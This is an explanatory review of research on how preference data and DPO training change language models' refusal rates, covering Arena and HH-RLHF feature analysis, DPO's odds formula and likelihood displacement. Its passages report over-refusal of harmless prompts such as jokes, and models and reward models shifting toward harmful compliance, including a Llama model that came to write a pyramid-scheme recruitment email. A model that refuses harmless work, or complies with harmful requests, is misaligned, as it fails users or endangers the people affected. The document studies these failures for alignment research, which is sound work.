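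Pasch set out to study refusals, so his categories covered only refusals and disclaimers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding whatever differences raters respond to. The paper applies it to seven preference datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions.

A dataset's measurable preferences are the ways in which its paired responses differ, and its expressed preferences are the differences that predict which response raters prefer. A dataset made up only of compliant responses, for instance, can't measure a preference about refusing.

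How much information a preference dataset contains about refusals depends heavily on how developers generate its responses. Participants in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and the responses often differ in whether they engage with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses with diverse values. None of the 31 features that the method found in Community Alignment describes refusing, so training on that dataset would probably provide little direct information about when to refuse.

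The first of the method's three steps starts with an embedding of each response, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a list that represents how the two differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

A sparse autoencoder makes the list readable. It is a small network that converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 feature values, sets all but about four of them to zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from those that remain. Leaving out constant terms, with e_A and e_B for the two embeddings:

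- encoding: z = keep the largest values of W₁(e_A − e_B)
- decoding: e_A − e_B ≈ W₂z

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ to make the rebuilt list as accurate as possible. Because the network can use so few features for each pair, it does best when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as the use of bullet points. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does. The network never receives the preference labels. Its features describe the text of the responses, whereas other methods use features computed inside the model being trained.

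In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and briefly describes how the responses differ. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's actual values. They discard features that no description matches reliably.

The third step is a logistic regression for each feature, which estimates how it relates to winning:

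Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns any number into a probability. β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning when the difference in length is held fixed. Without the length term, a dislike of short responses could look like a dislike of refusals, which tend to be short.

On average, the features predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. The features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

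### What raters prefer in different datasets

Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, comparing a response that has the feature with one whose opponent has it. These are the results most relevant to refusals:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
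| PRISM | Gives an informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

Refusing had the largest effect of any feature on Arena. The refusing response won 31 points less often than its opponent, or roughly 35% of the time against 65%. The effect is smaller than in Pasch's data, probably because the feature also picks up weaker forms of not engaging. It was active in 16% of pairs, while a judge model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%.

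In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. The win rate only compares two responses, so the winners weren't necessarily good refusals, which Chehbouni and colleagues found to be rare in that dataset. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by the same amount, in more than twice as many pairs. A model trained on this data could learn both to avoid violent requests and to answer everything else more directly.

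All of these figures are correlations. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text are associated with a win rate 19 points higher, and refusals seldom have any of them. The regressions control for length but not formatting, so some of the 31 points may reflect formatting. As Movva and colleagues point out, though, a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the raters' choices. Explaining why a model refuses less after preference training therefore requires knowing which features the preferred responses have, whatever the raters' reasons for preferring them.

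### Relabelling 1,000 pairs

Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature. In most of them, one response appropriately refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. Raters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. A dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain this, because the 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual content didn't change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

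They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, and trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 3B on the original and the edited data. They tested these models on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model gives the best response the highest score, with chance at 25%.

With the original labels, the reward model scored 8.9% on the safety questions, so far below chance that it must have learned to prefer unsafe responses. With 1,000 pairs relabelled, it scored 46.2%, while its results on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

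Because the researchers changed the labels directly, the experiment is causal evidence that a fairly small set of labels strongly affected what the reward model learned about safety. It doesn't show how many refusals a chat model would keep, because a chat model, unlike a reward model, generates its own responses and usually starts with refusals learned in SFT. The maths and instruction scores also don't measure whether the edited labels made the reward model favour refusals of harmless requests.

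The same edit raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points on the Elo scale that Arena uses to rank models, and it moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. A developer who tunes a model to do well on Arena therefore has a reason to reduce its refusals, even if the developer never trains on the votes.

### Mixing datasets that disagree

Developers commonly combine several preference datasets, and standard training doesn't record which raters supplied which label. For example, one source might contribute 2,000 refusal-compliance pairs on harmful prompts, with the refusal preferred in 20% of them, and another might contribute 1,000, with the refusal preferred in 85%. The refusal would then be preferred in 1,250 of the 3,000 pairs, or 42%, so the combined labels would favour compliance even though the second source favours refusal. With 1,000 pairs from each source, the refusal would be preferred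 in 52.5%, which is almost no overall preference.

A model might also distinguish the sources by prompt style, and could then learn to refuse blunt provocations like those in HH-RLHF but comply with the longer creative requests common among Arena's unsafe examples. An average over the mixture would hide this, so an auditor should calculate refusal coverage separately for each source. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways, but their relabelling experiment used only Arena data.

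The Arena and HH-RLHF preferences may conflict less than they appear to. The Arena feature covers refusals of all kinds, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violent and illegal requests. A rater could consistently dislike most refusals and still want a model to refuse violent and illegal requests. The autoencoder can't easily separate these refusals from others because its input contains only the responses, and a short refusal may include nothing about the request.

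### When a vote against a refusal is right

Many of the refusals that Arena users rejected may have been mistakes. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals answered prompts that the moderation filter didn't flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. His counts imply that unflagged prompts accounted for about three quarters of the comparisons that ethical refusals lost. Training on those votes could correct over-refusal, while reversing them would teach a model to refuse prompts such as jokes.

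The filter misses some harmful requests, so the true share of mistaken refusals is probably lower. Refusals also lost about four in five of the decided comparisons on flagged prompts, where votes against them are harder to defend. Over-refusal can explain many of the votes, but probably not all.

Even the clearest cases involve judgement. One of the pairs that Movva and colleagues present as unsafe involves a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who is hinted to have eaten the other passengers. One model declined to write it because it implied harmful acts. The other wrote it, using only hints, and won the vote. Many people would call that refusal a mistake. Far fewer would object to a refusal in another pair, which involves a sexual relationship between a woman and her dog. Both were among the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, so a rule that relabels pairs by that feature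 alone would treat them alike. Checking the prompt first would let a developer reverse the votes that reward harmful compliance and keep those that correct over-refusal.

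## How DPO's implicit reward sets the odds of refusing

How far a preference label moves a model depends on the training objective. With DPO, a narrow majority against refusals can be enough to remove most of them. DPO has a setting, beta, that limits how far the model may move. If a model refuses a certain prompt 90% of the time and is trained on labels that favour the refusal in 40% of comparisons, in theory it ends up refusing about 13.5% of the time when beta is 0.1 and 80% of the time when beta is 0.5. These figures follow from the derivation of DPO, which also explains why real training tends to stop before reaching them.

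### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a reward r(x, y) measures how good response y is for prompt x. The model π should earn a high average reward without drifting far from the reference model π_ref:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

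The second term penalises the model for drifting from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the model's own responses, and it is zero only when the two models agree. Beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty.

For any one prompt, the best possible model has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

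Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

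Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, which is positive for responses that are more likely under the trained model than under the reference model, and negative for those that are less likely. The second term depends only on the prompt.

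The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Only the difference between the rewards matters, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward β log Z(x) cancels. DPO then puts the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is:

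loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The quantity m is the reward margin, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

### Which pairs get the largest updates

Training follows the gradient of this loss, which for one pair is:

gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The bracket is the direction that raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. When training starts, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of one half. As the margins change, the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get the most weight, and those it ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no further effect. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, one at +2 has a weight of 0.12,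 and one at +5 has a weight of less than 0.01.

The ranking here is relative to the reference model. A pair where the SFT checkpoint strongly prefers the rejected response starts with the same weight as one where it already prefers the chosen response, because DPO measures only how much the model's log-probabilities have changed from that checkpoint's.

### The odds formula

Now apply the optimum to a prompt with one refusal and one compliant answer. Dividing the formula for the refusal by the formula for the answer removes Z(x) again:

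new odds of refusing = old odds × exp[(reward of refusal − reward of answer) / β]

If a share α of raters prefers the refusal, the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model is log[α/(1 − α)]. The multiplier is then [α/(1 − α)] raised to the power 1/β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives this form.

In the example, the old odds are 90 to 10, or 9. With α = 0.4, the ratio α/(1 − α) is two thirds. A beta of 0.1 raises that to the tenth power, about 0.017, so the new odds are 0.156 and the model refuses 13.5% of the time. With a beta of 0.5, the power is only 2. The odds fall from 9 to 4, which is a refusal rate of 80%. The same calculation for other label shares gives:

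| Labels favouring the refusal | Refusal rate at the optimum, β = 0.1 | Refusal rate at the optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 62% |
| 40% | 13.5% | 80% |
| 45% | 55% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 95% |

With the smaller beta, lowering the share of labels that favour refusal from 45% to 40% cuts the refusal rate by more than 40 percentage points. So an auditor can't conclude from a nearly even split that the labels will have little effect.

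The gradient weights explain why the model settles at this point and doesn't stop refusing altogether. At the optimum, the refusal's reward is 0.405 below the answer's, which gives a weight of 0.6 to pairs where the refusal was preferred and 0.4 to pairs where the answer was preferred. Since the refusal was preferred in 40% of pairs and the answer in 60%, the two groups' gradients cancel.

With a beta of 0.5, the optimal model still refuses four times out of five, even though most raters prefer the answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They write the formula in logarithms, so that the reward difference divided by beta is added to the reference model's log odds. If the reference model's log odds against the response raters prefer are larger than that amount, the optimal model also favours the other response. In the example,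 raters would have to prefer the answer more than 75% of the time for the model to refuse less than half the time. With a beta of 0.1, the threshold is about 55%.

Yang and colleagues treat this as a flaw, because DPO can reduce its loss while the model still prefers the response that people rejected. When a model starts with a strong tendency to refuse, the same effect can protect it against raters who reward harmful compliance, but it can also preserve over-refusals that the raters were right to reject.

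### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that α is the true share of people who would prefer the refusal. Most public datasets have only one label per pair, as Chen and colleagues note. If a single vote for the answer is treated as the true share, α is 0 and the optimal model never refuses. The 40% in the example therefore has to come from labels on many similar prompts, and the model has to treat those prompts alike. If it memorised each pair separately, it could push every margin as far as possible toward that pair's one label.

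The example also has only two responses, but a real model can refuse or comply in many ways. Adding up the optimal policy's probabilities over all refusals and all compliant answers gives the same formula, but the multiplier is now the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's refusals divided by the same average over its compliant answers. When β is small, a few highly rewarded answers can dominate that average. Suppose refusals and answers all have the same reward, except for one compliant answer in a hundred whose reward is 0.5 higher. With a β of 0.1, that answer becomes about 148 times as likely relative to the others as it was under the reference model, which lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 78%, while a β of 0.5 barely changes the rate.

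The reward difference may also come from something other than raters' views on refusing. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) splits the optimum into a term for each concept that the reward favours, such as helpfulness or safety. If the concepts are independent, these terms add up in the logarithm of a response's probability. Some of the terms may be accidental. If raters had no view on refusing but gave formatted lists an extra reward of 0.2, and only the compliant answers contained lists, training with a beta of 0.1 would lower the refusal rate from 90% to 55%. Earlier results from Chatbot Arena suggest this could happen in practice, since formatted responses there win more often and refusals seldom have formatting.

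### Why real training stops short

Chen and colleagues compared real models with the optimum by checking how often a model gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Tulu 2 7B, an open model trained with DPO, did so for 42% of pairs in one dataset, while the formula predicted 99% for a typical beta. Raw probabilities are hard to compare when responses differ greatly in length, but the gap was still large after adjusting for length, at 53% against a predicted 97%.

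They then trained three models of up to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and tracked individual pairs. In Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order.

This follows from the loss function. If the reference model's log probability for the rejected response is higher by c than for the preferred one, the ranking flips only once the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). For two long texts, c could easily be 50. With a beta of 0.1, the loss would then have to drop from 0.693, where every pair starts, to 0.007, and by that point the pair's gradient weight is under 0.01. Developers also have good reason not to train that long, because in the same experiments, models that had moved far from the reference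 model ranked more pairs correctly but produced responses that a GPT-4 judge rated lower.

Refusal rates can still change substantially. Chen and colleagues tracked the ranking of two exact texts, whereas a refusal rate covers all the ways of refusing. Taking a model from 90% refusals to 50% lowers the log odds by only 2.2, which is a margin of 0.22 when beta is 0.1. Training can produce this change long before it reaches the optimum, and the large drops in refusals that Lu and colleagues measured in OLMo 2 show that it happens in practice.

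When training stops early, a smaller beta doesn't necessarily produce a larger shift in the log odds, even though it allows one eventually. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) shows that with plain gradient descent the reward margin initially grows in proportion to beta squared. The log odds are the margin divided by beta, so they change in proportion to beta and shift more slowly at first when beta is smaller. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam that rescale the gradients, which removes much of this difference. Beta then matters mainly later in training, because it determines how quickly a pair's weight in the gradient falls as the log odds shift. After a shift of 5, the weight is 0.38 with a beta of 0.1 but only 0.08 with a beta of 0.5. The table of optimal refusal rates is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its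 size.

### Which preferences a model learns first

If training ends early, the order in which a model learns its preferences affects how the final model behaves. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B various personas, such as agreeableness. For each persona, they had 500 statements that fit it and 500 that didn't. They asked the model whether it would say each statement, and the preferred response was "Yes" for statements that fit and "No" for the others.

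Im and Li found that the loss fell faster for personas whose two groups of statements were further apart in the model's embeddings, a distance they call distinguishability. The pattern held whether they trained only the last layer or the whole model, and again with Mistral-7B. When they trained two personas together, the model generally learned the more distinguishable one first.

They also give a formula for the first update. Let bᵢ be the average embedding of the "Yes" prompts for behaviour i minus the average for its "No" prompts, and let b̄ be the mean of bᵢ over all behaviours. The priority of behaviour i is proportional to the dot product b̄ · bᵢ, which measures how far the shared update moves the model in the direction that separates that behaviour's "Yes" and "No" prompts. If the vectors for two behaviours are orthogonal and one is four times as long as the other, its behaviour gets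 16 times the priority.

The priority can also be negative, and then the first update makes the model worse at that behaviour. This could happen when one part of a dataset trains a model to refuse blunt requests for violence and another trains it to answer harmless questions that use violent wording. The same features may be associated with refusing in the first part and with answering in the second, so training would at first improve the behaviour with the larger separation and worsen the other.

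By the same reasoning, a model should learn early to treat weapon-making requests differently from recipes, and only later to distinguish "how do I kill a Python process" from a threat. This is an inference, because Im and Li tested yes-or-no answers about personas, not refusals. If it holds, a short DPO run would change how readily a model answers in general before it made the model better at telling borderline prompts apart.

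Im and Li reversed the preference labels and trained again, starting either from the base model or from the model they had already trained with DPO. The DPO model learned the reversed preferences faster because its first round of training had pulled the two groups of prompts further apart. On HH-RLHF, the early steps of the reversed training undid most of the original training. A clear internal separation between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer may therefore make refusals easier to remove if later training data favour compliance.

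### Prompts that no pair covers

Most prompts a model will receive appear in no preference pair, so the DPO loss contains no term for them. The refusal rate on these prompts still changes, because every update alters weights that the model uses for all prompts.

Im and Li's paper on generalisation works out the effect for responses of a single token. The margin on a new prompt changes at a rate proportional to a sum over the training pairs, in which each pair contributes the product of three things:

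- its current gradient weight;
- whether it has the same chosen and rejected responses as the new comparison (+2 if it does, −2 if they are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no response in common);
- the similarity between the embeddings of the two prompts.

In the audit's invented dataset, for example, the preferred response to harmful prompts is the refusal in 60 pairs and the compliant answer in 90. For harmless prompts, the counts are 20 and 300. These counts leave out pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, because we treat "refuse" and "comply" as the only two possible responses. At the first training step, every pair has equal weight, so the pull towards refusing a new prompt is proportional to −30 times its similarity to the harmful prompts, minus 280 times its similarity to the harmless ones. If both similarities are positive, this step makes the model more likely to comply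 with the new prompt, however harmful it is.

Suppose the developer relabels the 90 bad pairs, so that every label on a harmful prompt favours refusing. For a new harmful prompt, the pull becomes 150 times its similarity to the harmful prompts minus 280 times its similarity to the harmless ones. If those similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, the total is 135 − 140, so the odds of refusing still fall slightly. If the second similarity is 0.3 instead, the total is 135 − 84, and the odds rise. Correct labels on harmful prompts are therefore not always enough, because much depends on how well the model already separates the two kinds of prompt. They may overlap considerably. In Llama-2-7B, Im and Li found high similarity even between statements about unrelated personas until they subtracted a component common to all of them.

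This describes only the first update. Harmful training pairs that move the wrong way then gain weight, so later updates correct them, along with similar new prompts. Longer responses add terms that depend on the individual tokens, but similarity between embeddings is still a factor in each of these terms.

Training can also make a model more likely to refuse. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, using the log probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, updates from harmful prompts aligned better with updates that would teach the model to refuse these lookalikes than with those that would teach it to answer them. Training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore tends to make it refuse the harmless lookalikes too, even when both are labelled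 correctly. The model's representations of the two kinds of prompt were visibly separate at the 13th layer but overlapped more in deeper layers. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but DPO also raises the probability of one response over another, so a similar effect is plausible.

Preference data can lack certain responses as well as certain prompts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if no pair contains a certain good response, such as a refusal, the loss cannot directly make it more likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves the stronger result that, when the pairs cover only some possible responses, a model can fit the preferences in the data accurately and still do arbitrarily badly on the objective from which DPO is derived. Such a model can shift probability onto responses that no rater saw.

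### How well the implicit reward generalises

If the implicit reward captured the meaning of a response, raising the reward of one polite refusal would raise the reward of other polite refusals too. Two papers tested this by comparing implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score directly from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones on UltraFeedback, Arena or HH-RLHF data, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, though the accuracy gap averaged only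 3% and was at most 7%. The gap appeared both when the prompts changed and when the prompts stayed the same but the responses came from a different model.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the problem largely to wording. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained several small models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When they paraphrased the responses, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had led the implicit models to prefer the paraphrased responses that disagreed.

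This happens because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so raising one word's probability can lower those of other words that fit the same place, as synonyms often do. Training on pairs whose chosen response begins "I'm sorry, but I can't" could therefore make that opening more likely and refusals worded differently less likely. The experiment is an extreme case, with only eight responses in all.

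Razin and colleagues' tests on ordinary data, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave smaller effects. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75% | 65% |
| UltraFeedback | Responses paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97% | 97% |
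| RewardMATH | Maths in different wording | 99% | 52% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Lin and colleagues found no gap between implicit and explicit rewards within a dataset, while Razin and colleagues found one of 10 points on UltraFeedback, perhaps because they used different models and training settings. Implicit rewards did better than explicit ones when the subject changed from chat to maths and code, but both papers found them less reliable when the wording or source of the responses changed. This matters for refusals because the refusals in a dataset tend to use a few stock phrasings. A developer who wants refusals to generalise should include refusals with varied wording, though neither paper tests this.

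### Reading the implicit reward as a diagnostic

Despite these limits, the implicit reward is useful for checking what DPO did to a model. It needs only the model before and after training, and no judge. For a held-out prompt, a researcher takes one refusal and one compliant answer, computes the log probability of each under both checkpoints, and subtracts:

change in log odds = [change in log probability of refusal] − [change in log probability of answer]

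Multiplying by β gives the margin between the two implicit rewards. This margin is comparable across prompts, but the separate rewards are not, because each omits its prompt's β log Z(x) term.

Averages over harmful, borderline and harmless prompts can then help to distinguish a general shift towards answering from a change in discrimination. These figures are invented:

| Harmful | Borderline | Harmless | Likely reading |
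|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | The model has become readier to answer everything |
| +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | It separates the kinds of prompt better |
| −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | It has lost warranted refusals and kept mistaken ones |

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of RewardBench 2, does a version of this using the implicit rewards of DPO models. Its safety section has 490 prompts where the refusal should score higher and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest where the answer should score higher. Tulu 2 70B, trained with DPO, ranked 83.9% of the pairs correctly, and a smaller DPO model, Matter 0.1 7B, ranked 66.3% correctly. A reward that always preferred the refusal would score 66.2%, so we can't tell from an overall score like Matter's whether a model distinguishes prompts it should refuse from prompts it should answer.

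The implicit reward margin also measures only how the model has changed relative to the reference model. In the example with a beta of 0.5, the margin moves towards compliance, but the model still refuses 80% of the time. To see which response the model now prefers, a researcher can leave out the reference model and compare the two responses' log probabilities, as Chen, Hao and colleagues do.

Length can distort both measures. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token add up in a long answer. If DPO raises the log probability of each token in a 400-token answer by 0.01, the total rises by 4, enough to outweigh a large change in a 20-token refusal. That gain may come entirely from formatting in the later paragraphs, which doesn't affect whether the model starts to answer. Dividing by length removes the accumulation, but as Chen, Malladi and colleagues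 point out, models don't generate text from length-adjusted probabilities. It helps to also score the first 20 or so tokens of both responses separately, since most refusals become apparent there.

A refusal that becomes a thousand times more likely still almost never appears if its probability was negligible to begin with. Razin and colleagues demonstrate this with a puzzle that involves finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. A model's implicit reward identified the correct routes 99% of the time, but the model couldn't generate any of them.

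It is therefore better to test responses that the model might actually write. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) generated refusals for training data by using a system prompt that told the SFT model to refuse. Human-written refusals were very improbable under that model, and using them as chosen responses made it refuse too much and forget other skills. Using the model's own refusals did not cause these problems. For the diagnostic, testing several differently worded refusals per prompt would also show whether the result depends on a single phrase.

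The margin can move towards refusing even while both responses become less likely. The model may then give a third kind of response more often, and only counting its actual responses would show this.

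## Why training on preferred refusals can still reduce refusing

Labelling a refusal as the chosen response doesn't guarantee that DPO will make it more likely, because the loss depends only on how probable the chosen response is relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model gives one refusal 10% of the time and a differently worded one 5% of the time, and a rater prefers the more common one. If training lowers them to 2% and 0.1%, the preferred refusal goes from 2 to 20 times as likely as the other. But together they lose almost 13 percentage points of probability, which must go to other responses.

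Preference training can lower the average log probability of the chosen responses even as the training loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign when the responses that become more likely are about as good, such as the same refusal in other words, and catastrophic when they are much worse, such as an answer to a harmful request.

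### Preferring "No" to "Never" and getting "Yes"

Razin and colleagues began with a single prompt and two one-token responses. The prompt asked the model whether it would make a certain statement. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on that prompt alone, then repeated this with other prompts.

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the average probability of "No" from 85% to 1%. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a separate token, lower-case "no" with a space before it. In Llama-3-8B, training the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Pairs with opposite meanings caused less of a shift in meaning. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the gains went to other spellings of "yes". Without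 the SFT round, only Gemma-2B, the third model, shifted towards words with a different meaning.

The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a hidden vector h, and each token z in its vocabulary has a vector W_z of its own. The token's score is the dot product W_z · h, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For this pair, DPO moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, so each token's score changes in proportion to

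W_z · (W_No − W_Never)

"No" and "Never" both express negation, and the subtraction removes most of what they share. If "Never" is more strongly negative, the remaining direction points away from negation. The table shows an invented example with two coordinates, one for negation and one for plainness, and a step of size 2 in the direction (−0.5, 1.0).

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
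|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1.0, 0.5) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| Never | (1.5, −0.5) | −2.5 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Yes | (−1.0, 0.5) | +2.0 | 10% | 46% |

The loss has improved because the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, but all the probability they lost has gone to "Yes".

The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but in real training they also change, which helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the token vectors could change, a chosen response of one token would never become less likely, so the fall requires a change in h. They also found that in Gemma-2B, the part of W_No − W_Never at right angles to W_No was about 20 times as long as the part along it, so a step in the direction of W_No − W_Never did very little to make "No" itself more likely. In OLMo-1B, it was only 1.4 times as long.

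### A similarity score for preference pairs

A longer response has a hidden vector for every token, so comparing two responses means comparing two sets of vectors. Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

S_w is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen response, and S_l is the same sum over the rejected one. The score rises as the two responses become more alike in the model's hidden representations, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. It doesn't predict which responses will gain probability. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

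The CHES score simplifies the theory behind it. In the full expression, each product of two hidden vectors has a coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES sets every coefficient to 1, although only around 69% were positive in practice. To test the simplified score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five points from lowest to highest, and trained a separate model on each set. In all three model families, higher-scoring sets always led to larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely. Ranking the pairs by edit distance (how many changes turn one text into the other) did not predict the falls.

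Response length can distort CHES scores for refusals. Hidden vectors within one model mostly point in similar directions, so a long rejected response raises the score regardless of its content. A 20-token refusal chosen over a 400-token harmful answer could therefore get a high score, even though an auditor would want to keep that pair. In their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues avoid this by using averages instead of sums of the hidden vectors, which gives two identical responses a score of 0.

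### Models trained only to refuse

That experiment used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and two models that already refused most of them, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. If only one was a refusal, it was always labelled as the preferred response. If both refused or both complied, a small reward model chose between them.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. In one of Llama's pairs, the prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both responses refused and ended by asking if there was something else the model could help with, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

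Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on the held-out test prompts. Training took only 12 updates, in one pass over about 370 prompts in batches of 32. The updates were large, though, because Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which training stayed stable, 50 times the rate in their other experiments.

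They also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, and each set lowered refusals about as much as the full data did. Neither kind of pair seems to contain information about whether to refuse, so an auditor who counts only pairs with one refusal and one compliant response could miss the cause of the drop in refusals.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent it:

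- They added a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response.
- They replaced the pairs with more distinct ones from SORRY-Bench, each with a refusal chosen over a non-refusal. A variety of models had written these responses, and people had labelled them.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

| Training data and loss | Change in chosen log probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
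|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| Original pairs with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Distinct pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the supervised term |

Models trained on the filtered data refused more often, even though the chosen refusals still became much less probable, so other refusals must have become more probable. A fall in the log probability of chosen responses during training therefore doesn't show that the model is refusing less often.

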